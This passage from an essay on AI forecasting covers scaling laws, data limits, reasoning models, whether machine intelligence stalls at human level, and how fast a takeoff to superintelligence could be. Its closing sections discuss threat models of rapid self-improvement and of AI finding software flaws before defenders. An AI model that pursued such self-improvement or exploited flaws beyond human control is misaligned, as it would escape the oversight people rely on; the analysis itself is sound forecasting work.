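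Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier Gopher used the same compute budget, with four times as many weights and about a fifth of the text, but Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

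Kaplan and colleagues had judged short training runs by readings taken partway through long ones, which understated how well short runs could do. Many of their models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. So their law fitted well over many orders of magnitude but was a poor guide to the next step up in scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, accordingly treats scaling laws as local empirical models instead of universal theorems. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputed the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their own fit.

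Hoffmann and colleagues also added a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the amount of text grows, but E never shrinks, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts E at 1.9 for its data. On that data, a loss of 2.9 could fall by at most 1.0, so no amount of compute would halve it. The exponent applies to the part of the loss above E, and later estimates of the exponent are larger than 0.05.

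| Fit | Exponent | Effect of ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 0.05 | Total loss falls 11% | About 1,000,000 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 0.093 | Excess loss falls 19% | About 1,700 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.154 | Excess loss falls 30% | About 90 times |

The rows aren't directly comparable, since the data and tokens differ. But the million-fold figure that people quote as proof that scaling is hopeless comes from the least favourable version of the law.

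### Why loss does not predict abilities

Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a piece of reasoning, such as the last number in a long sum, and a new model raises the probability of the right answer on those tokens from 10% to 90%. Its loss on them falls by ln 9, or about 2.2. The model has learned to do sums, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002, which is too small to notice on the loss curve.

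A smooth improvement can also produce a sudden change in what a model can finish. If a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Sarma and colleagues describe research suggesting that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of all-or-nothing scoring like this, and that they look gradual when researchers measure probabilities instead. This helps forecasters who know in advance which task to measure, but it helps less with a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test, or with one that matters only when the whole task succeeds.

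In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by log-perplexity, another name for this loss. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. Loss is a decent measure of progress in pre-training, but a government that set a threshold at a particular loss would be guessing what a model at that threshold could do.

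### How much of recent progress was scale

The gains from more compute, better algorithms and better post-training multiply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) collects estimates from early 2025. Training compute for leading models was growing about 4.5 times a year, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and improvements after pre-training contributed roughly another factor of three. The combined gain is 4.5 × 3 × 3, or about 40 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, raw compute accounts for about 41% of that gain.

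Compute's share of progress is very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, reports published estimates of yearly gains from pre-training software that range from 1.1 to 300 times. The post's best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. If compute grew 4.5 times a year, its share of progress would be 40% with software gains of 10 times a year, 68% with gains of 2 times and 28% with gains of 50 times. So scale was a large part of progress, but it could have been more or less than half.

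OpenAI's figures show that the role of scaling also changed over time. In the data Pachocki released, the loss of OpenAI's base models (models before any post-training) barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, except for the unusually large GPT-4.5. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models.

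### The reasoning models of 2024

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out long reasoning before answering. AlphaGo had already used reinforcement learning in 2016, and by 2022 researchers knew that language models did better at mathematics when they wrote out their steps. OpenAI's new contribution was a method that improved performance with extra compute, both during reinforcement learning and when the model answered.

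Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates the effect. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In its rough illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The benefit varies by task, and Epoch AI based the tenfold saving in pre-training on limited data.

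The first step can't have been scaling, because total compute went down, but what followed was mostly scaling. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase this kind of post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and each further tenfold increase would then take far more compute than the whole original model. Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to last little more than a year.

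People on both sides can therefore cite o1 as evidence. Believers in scaling can call it a modest recipe of the kind that companies routinely find once they have enough compute to experiment. Sceptics can reply that pre-training was no longer producing enough improvement for the compute it used, and that the field needed a new idea to keep progressing. Either way, o1 was one of the most important changes in AI since the transformer, yet hardly anyone treated it as the breakthrough that would justify alarm.

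Each whole-numbered GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times more training compute than the last, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out a few months earlier. OpenAI could get more from post-training a smaller model, and it lacked the time and data to do the same at GPT-4.5's size. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's compute in 2024 went on experiments. A company with less compute could not have tested some of the new ideas of those years.

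*Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimated that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as a model with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute should have, though many people took its cool reception as proof that scaling had stopped working. The estimate was extrapolated from Meta's eight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 405 billion weights and were released close together in 2024, so differences in method should have been small. More scale had produced the expected gain, but other ways of improving models cost less.

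Larger models then came back. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had big new base models. In Pachocki's data, loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Raschka welcomed this as rare evidence from inside a closed company in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of code that the models had not trained on. The researcher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact.

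Even if the fall in loss is real, scale may not have caused it, because better data and methods also lower loss. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) claims that this small company matched a leading open base model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with about one-fiftieth of the compute, though this is the company's own account and needs checking. OpenAI could have made similar gains, and its graph doesn't separate them from the effect of larger training runs.

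### Where better methods came from

Gundlach and colleagues tested whether better methods came from a steady supply of inventions between 2012 and 2023, a period in which an earlier study had estimated that pre-training became 22,000 times more efficient. They took a small transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the transformer's replacement of the older LSTM network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7.

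The missing gains seem to depend on scale. An LSTM reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the compute that developers used in 2023 implies a 352-fold gain from the transformer. Moving from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's multiplies that gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the change of recipe account for 88% of the total.

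If this is right, much of what people have measured as progress in methods was due to scaling. Suppose nobody invents anything for five years but developers keep building larger transformers. Efficiency would appear to improve every year when measured against an LSTM with the same compute, but would show no improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The result depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and according to Epoch AI's post on software progress, an earlier version of the study involved "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would greatly change the multipliers. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on data.

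Data may be the larger omission. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with the published recipe and public text collection of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. Beren, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, had already argued that the gains people credit to algorithms come mainly from better data. Differences in study design help reconcile these findings with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han started two years after the transformer appeared, so their baseline already included its gain. Gundlach and colleagues held the data fixed, so they could not measure the effect of improving it.

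Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Many of its results made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable, and that wouldn't show up in an experiment on small models. Large models may also benefit less from carefully filtered text, because they have room to learn from almost anything.

### Running out of text

By Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, training with 100 times the compute requires 10 times the text. If compute grows 4.5 times a year, the demand for text roughly doubles each year. Patel and Han report that developers now train models on up to 100 times the text the rule gives for their size, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The supply of text grows much more slowly. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good, public, human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

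When text runs out, D stops growing in the formula above. Developers can still make N larger, but the term B/D^β stays constant and the returns fall. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, projects that the leading model of 2028 will have about a quarter of the text it could use, and the leading model of 2031 about a fifteenth. Partly for this reason, the post predicts less progress from 2028 to 2031 than from 2026 to 2028. This is one person's projection and includes many guesses, but it illustrates how a data limit would probably slow progress over years without stopping it suddenly.

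There are several ways around the limit, and none is certain to work. One is to reuse text. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026) found that loss on a fixed dataset kept falling as they added compute, provided they used much larger models, adjusted the training to prevent memorisation and averaged several models together. They note that a person has perhaps 100 trillion synapses and learns from about 200 million tokens, so training a very large network on little text is not absurd. Their most striking figures extrapolate far beyond anything they trained.

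Developers can also have models write new training text. Patel and Han did not test this and consider it a crucial open question. With reinforcement learning, the model's own attempts become the data, but someone has to supply the problems and a way to check the answers. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that this work grew from under a quarter to over half of the data supplier's training business in about six months. A Scale AI manager said skills learned this way carry over to new tasks only to a limited extent. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examined whether data limits would stop rapid progress and concluded that they would only slow it.

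### Do known methods suffice?

People who think known methods are enough often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. It argues that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. But this doesn't show that today's general methods are enough. Sutton said in 2025 that language models were a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from experience.

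The scaling hypothesis is the stronger claim that current methods will reach general intelligence with more compute and data and only routine improvements. Its supporters point out that the scaling laws have held over an enormous range and that nobody has given a good reason for them to fail at any particular point. A single method has also produced competence in programming, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. The weak point in the argument is that the laws predict loss, and general intelligence might require something that lower loss does not bring.

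Many prominent researchers think scaling alone won't produce human-level AI. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that nobody will get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". He thinks such models lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Ilya Sutskever, whose work did much to start the era of scaling, now thinks it is over. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dates the age of scaling from 2020 to 2025 and expects another age of research from 2026. In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, though they may have disagreed about whether reasoning models counted as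 a "current approach".

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI companies pay for separate training environments to teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel argues that they would not need to if they were close to an AI that learned on the job as people do. A company might still pay for such training because it is quicker, and a system with enough trained skills could be dangerous without learning as people do. But Patel identifies the right disagreement, which is whether training on thousands of tasks eventually produces a general learner or only a long list of skills.

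Both sides have made predictions that failed. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but by 2023 chatbots were answering such questions correctly. He also argued that if each token has some chance e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n, and long answers are therefore bound to fail. If e were 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens would almost never be right. Reasoning models often get answers that long right because they can notice and correct mistakes, a possibility the formula excludes.

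In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". If the title meant that progress in general would stop, it was wrong. GPT-3 had scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and by 2024 scores had passed 86%. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, as the invented citations in early drafts of the RAND study show. He can also argue that today's agents, which combine a network with ordinary software, are closer to the hybrid systems he recommended than to a language model alone.

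On the other side, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected Kaplan and colleagues' recipe little more than two years after it appeared, and the expectation that each GPT would be a hundred times larger than the last ended with GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at programming than a smaller model from Anthropic. Scaling has not given models long-term memory, and most still need vastly more text than a child hears. Dario Amodei's forecast that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 is still disputed, for the same reasons that every claim about AGI is hard to settle.

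Claims that language models could never do some specific thing have held up worse than the general claim that more ideas are needed. The field has needed new ideas since 2020, but they have been moderate ones, and companies with a lot of compute have found them fairly quickly. A sceptic now has to argue that the next one will be much harder to find.

### If the breakthrough has already happened

If only scaling remains, the last necessary idea is already public, and there is no new method to wait for. That idea might be the transformer of 2017 or the reasoning recipe of 2024. The remaining steps would be larger training runs, each producing a somewhat better system. At the growth rate of 40 times a year estimated above, a system that needed 1,000 times more effective compute would be less than two years away, and it could arrive without anything that looked like a discovery. The only signs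 of progress would be what AI systems could do and the effects they had.

A new idea might also go unnoticed. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unimportant in small tests. Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* The hypothetical method improves efficiency by 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in one of 10^25. Researchers who tried it on a small model could reasonably take it for one of dozens of minor improvements.

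People who think a larger idea is missing have a better reason to wait for one, but they should expect less time after it comes. ChatGPT came out more than five years after a paper on translation introduced the transformer, partly because the necessary computers and money were not yet available. Both are available now. Sutskever describes the new period as an age of research "just with big computers", and a company that found the missing idea could test it at full scale within months. Doubt about scaling therefore makes premise 2 of the argument for waiting more plausible and premise 3 less so.

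## Whether human level is a stopping point

Even if larger training runs, or one more idea, produced a system that matched human experts at nearly all intellectual work, someone could still expect progress to stop there until another discovery. If they were right, human-level AI would be a fairly safe sign to wait for, because people would have time to respond before superintelligence arrived.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three ways a system could surpass human experts. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence does intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people do work that chimpanzees can't. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom thought that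 each form could eventually lead to the others. If so, a system whose only advantage was speed or numbers could still end up building a better kind of mind.

### Speed and numbers

Bostrom's case that AI could think faster than people starts with hardware. Computer components switch about ten million times faster than neurons, and signals travel between them about two million times faster. An artificial mind wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, because it might need many more steps per thought. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) suggests that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people.

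An estimate based on today's models is more modest. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, they wrote about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a commercial model, writing that much takes 83 minutes. A model that never had to wait could do about 17 days' work every 24 hours, and faster chips would raise this without any change to the model. In practice, it would often have to wait for experiments to finish.

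A company that has trained one expert-level model can also run as many copies as its computers allow, whereas training one human expert takes decades. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, point out that a copy can include everything the original has learned on the job.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies one developer could run. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, so the calculation is

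10^13 tokens a day / (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million, and they allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that:

- an expert-level system costs no more to run than today's models
- it needs no more tokens for a day's work than models used on the benchmark
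- the developer uses all of this computing power for research and none for customers.

All three are generous. The first system to reach expert level might be very expensive to run, as o3 was on the first ARC test. But if a day's work took 100 times as much computing power and customers used 90% of the total, the estimate would fall by a factor of 1,000, to 20,000 researchers. That is still probably more than any AI company employs.

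Whether this would be superintelligence depends on how well the copies worked together. Genewein and colleagues call AI superintelligent only if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count groups of AI systems. Copies can directly share what they learn, and one AI manager could talk to every worker, so a group might need much less bureaucracy than a human organisation.

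### Why many experts may not equal one better mind

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player alive, played a game against "the World". Four strong players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed the options and voted. Kasparov won, though the game was close and lasted 62 moves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses his win as an example of how much difference one better mind can make.

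Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 1,000 copies has an independent 1% chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. But if the proof requires an idea that the model never produces, all 1,000 fail. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much near-identical models gain from working together. Chan and colleagues accept that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

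The historical evidence is inconclusive. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader pointed out that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's far larger scientific workforce has not produced a proportionate number of Newtons. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries, which would slow a brilliant mind as well as a large group. Nobody in the discussion had data to distinguish these explanations.

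Large numbers of human-level AI systems should therefore outperform people at work that can be divided into parts, such as searching millions of lines of software for flaws, but they may not where progress depends on one difficult idea.

### How narrow the human range is

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have both argued that quality won't stop at human level either. We spend our lives comparing people, so the gap between a dull person and Einstein seems enormous. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two are close together. Their brains share the same design and are roughly the same size, about three times that of a chimpanzee's. Human brains also had to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, limits that don't apply to a data centre. There is therefore no obvious reason for a process that makes machines more intelligent to stop within the human range, and it might cross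 that range quickly.

These are separate claims, and we can test both against tasks where machines went from amateur to expert level.

| Task | Roughly amateur level | Champion or expert level | Years between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draughts | 1962, a program won a game against a strong amateur | 1994, Chinook became world champion | 32 |
| Chess | 1967, Mac Hack VI beat a club player in a tournament | 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov | 30 |
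| Go | About 2008, programs matched good amateurs | 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 8 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2012, the best network made about three times as many errors as a practised person | 2015, networks made slightly fewer errors | 3 |
| Competition mathematics | 2023, GPT-4 solved most school word problems | 2025, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2 |

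The starting dates are debatable. Go programs had played at beginner level since the 1980s, so counting from then would give about 30 years instead of eight. The table is still evidence against the claim that machines always cross the human range quickly. In chess they took three decades, during which computers became many thousands of times faster. More recent crossings took less time, but developers were also spending far more.

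The evidence is stronger for the claim that machines don't stop at human level. Chess and Go programs are now far stronger than any person, and they needed no special method to get past the champion. However, the tasks in the table all have clear scores, and the table can't include tasks where machines are still worse than people, such as housework. Five successes therefore don't show that every ability will follow the same path.

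Quality superintelligence is a distinct kind of superintelligence under Bostrom's definition, which concerns what people can do in practice, though some people doubt this. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asks whether machines could have dimensions of intelligence that people, as general thinkers, couldn't fathom. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out every step of any computer program, but a model with 100 billion weights performs about 200 billion operations for each token, so at one operation a second the first token would take more than 6,000 years.

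### Learning from people, and learning without them

A better reason to expect a plateau is that language models learn from human writing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that a model that imitates its examples perfectly will match but not surpass whoever produced them. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same limit in systems that learn by watching experts act.

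A model trained to imitate people can somewhat outperform them. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model only on games by weak chess players, rated up to 1,000, and it played at about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so always choosing the most likely move works rather like a majority vote and removes many of the errors. But it can't supply an idea that none of the players has. The gain disappeared when the researchers used games by players rated up to 1,500.

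AlphaGo and its successor show that a system can keep improving when it stops depending on human examples. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo's network to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it play against versions of itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only imitated people. The full system beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It started with the rules and random moves, and improved by repeating a cycle:

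1. The network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning.
2. A search looks ahead from those suggestions and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
3. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner.
4. The improved network guides the next search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained the same kind of network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught one was beating it within a day of training.

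Its successor AlphaZero also learned chess, and beat the leading program of the time while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. It must have been better at judging which positions to examine. This is close to what Bostrom meant by quality, though only within a board game.

Go is unusually suited to this method because a computer can simulate it perfectly and always determine who won. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million, and nobody can run a company or a clinical trial that many times to see what works. The comparison shows that human examples needn't limit a system's ability where reliable feedback is easy to get, but not whether the same is true elsewhere.

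### Research mathematics in 2026

Of the subjects language models are trained on, mathematics is the most like Go, because a program can check the work. It can compare a final answer with the known one, or check a whole proof written in a formal language such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had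 learned very little from it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Mint reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

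Many of the most important claims lacked independent verification in mid-October.

| Claim | State of outside checking in mid-October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed it was technically correct |
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions | No independent confirmation |
| Solution of the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s | No independent confirmation |
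| Proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8 | No independent confirmation |
| Solution of the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, in geometry | Mathematicians had yet to assess it |
| Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about how hard certain problems are for computers | Genewein and colleagues list only "candidate" refutations |
| Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about quantum computers | Written in Lean, but Genewein and colleagues still call it a proposed proof |

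The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that VentureBeat reported in November is also unconfirmed. A proof in Lean is much less likely to contain a mistaken step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's claim that nearly every October paper came from one agent given one prompt has not been confirmed either. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results.

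One recent reason for this caution is that, in October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. It had actually found solutions that other people had already published, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The same mistake is much less likely with Navier–Stokes, because the problem is so famous that an earlier solution would have been hard to miss.

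If the Navier–Stokes proof is right, a model trained largely on human writing has done something no person had managed. That would be strong evidence that, at least in mathematics, training on human work doesn't limit a model to human ability. It would be weaker evidence that the model has a better kind of mind, because human mathematicians were already close to a solution and the model may have combined their ideas with unusual speed and persistence.

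Genewein and colleagues discuss a related limit, which they call the abstraction barrier. Current models inherit concepts such as force and causality from people. They argue that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would be very unlikely to reach general relativity by reasoning alone. On this view, models might work through human concepts with superhuman speed and memory but still be unable to discover the next important one. Nobody has run this experiment at the scale of a modern model, partly because far too little text survives from before Newton. If a proof introduced a concept that mathematicians then adopted, that would be evidence against the barrier, but according to NPR, the Navier–Stokes proof hadn't yet done so.

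### Where nobody can check the answer

The argument that AI would surpass people is weaker in fields without a quick test of success. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to depend more on slow, noisy or expensive feedback from the real world. In history, management or foreign policy, people may disagree for decades about whether a decision was good. A model trained on human ratings learns to produce what the raters prefer, which may be a persuasive answer rather than a correct one.

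Training a model on human ratings needn't limit it to the raters' level, because judging is often easier than doing. Many readers can recognise a better novel than they could write. But the method fails when raters can no longer tell which of two answers is better. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it unsolved for general intelligence beyond human level. AI could help people check answers, but someone would then have to check that AI's work.

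A system might therefore far surpass people in mathematics and programming but remain near expert level in politics, unless the reasoning skills it learned in fields where answers can be checked also improve its political reasoning.

### Chollet's objection

In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, who created the ARC test, challenged the idea of a scale of intelligence that rises far above people. He argued that intelligence is specific to a body, environment and culture, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that most of what makes people capable lies outside their brains, in language, books and tools. He noted that most people with extremely high IQs don't solve important problems, while some great scientists had only moderately high IQs. He concluded that a better brain would soon be limited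 by its surroundings.

He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem. No method does better than any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, so on this view every intelligence must specialise in some problems.

In a reply published the same year, Yudkowsky pointed out that the real world, unlike an average of all possible problems, has regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them can use them in many places. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet they got people to the Moon. Culture can't explain the whole difference between people and chimpanzees, since chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn to do science. The comparison of IQs covers only the human range, which may be narrow for the reasons given above.

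The strongest part of Chollet's argument is that a mind's surroundings limit its intelligence. This applies less well to today's models than to the isolated machine many people imagined in 2017, because today's models train on much of civilisation's writing and can use its software. They still depend on the physical world for new facts, which limits how fast they can learn but doesn't set that limit at human level.

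There is also a mathematical definition of a general scale. The Legg–Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use to support their informal definitions, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, μ is an environment it might face, and V is the total reward the system can expect there. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The score adds up the results across every environment a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. No system can reach the theoretical maximum, because calculating the ideal behaviour is impossible even with unlimited time.

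So "more generally intelligent than a person" has a coherent meaning. But nobody can calculate the score, and the weights depend on the language the programs are written in. Chollet could also reply that an average over all those imaginary worlds is weak evidence of success in ours.

Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, made a related objection in *machine learning futures 6* (2016). People can think far more than they can communicate, and he argued that this limit shapes human intelligence. Computers barely have it, so they might never reproduce abilities that depend on it, such as emotional intelligence. That would be a reason to expect machines to stay worse than people at some things, though they could still be far better at others.

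### Problems that yield little to more intelligence

Even if machines could become far more intelligent than people, the extra intelligence might not help much. In draughts, for example, researchers proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and Marion Tinsley, the greatest human player, lost fewer than ten games in over 40 years. A superintelligence could hardly have done better than draw nearly every game against him.

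Other problems have no such ceiling but become harder very quickly. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so checking every possibility one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. A computer a million times faster could search fewer than four moves further this way. Genewein and colleagues also list limits that apply to any mind, such as the speed of light, incomplete measurements and experiments that take time.

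One reply is that intelligence can change the method as well as speed it up. AlphaZero, for example, didn't check every move. Another is that small differences between people already seem to matter a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that researchers differ only modestly in brain size and education, yet in some fields the best are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. This is less convincing than it sounds because the main evidence is citations. Scientists tend to cite work that is already well known, so a hundredfold gap in citations could come from a much smaller gap in ability.

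The objection holds for some problems, and it is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence could quickly cure every disease or predict the weather months ahead. But a system could be dangerous without doing either. To find a software flaw before the defenders do, it only has to be better at it than they are. Astra could already find flaws in well-protected software.

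## How fast abilities would grow after the threshold

Whether growth is fast or slow depends on what people have to finish in the meantime. Suppose researchers need two years after a warning sign to develop and install a safeguard. If a dangerous system arrives five years after the sign, they have three years to spare, but if it arrives after one year, the safeguard comes a year too late. Premise 3 of the argument for waiting is, in effect, that there will be time to spare.

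Many writers use "fast" to mean something much more extreme. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes the best-known definitions of a fast takeoff, the usual name for a rapid rise to superintelligence. Bostrom meant minutes, hours or days, and Yudkowsky meant weeks or less. A rise that took 18 months would not be fast by either definition, but it would still leave the safeguard in the example unfinished. Rejecting a takeoff within weeks as absurd therefore doesn't make premise 3 safe.

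### The older dispute

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought one project might find a few deep insights, after which its AI would improve itself too quickly for anyone else to catch up. He compared this with a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom triggers slightly less than one more on average, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly above one.

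Hanson expected progress to come from many modest innovations, which companies would sell to one another or copy, so that no project got far ahead. But by analogy with the farming and industrial revolutions, he thought the world economy might one day double every few weeks or months. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether growth would be spread across the economy or concentrated in one place.

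Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a third view in 2018. He expected that AI slightly worse than AGI would come first and would already be extremely useful. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently. Even a slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change in history, but people would see several years of it before the steepest part.

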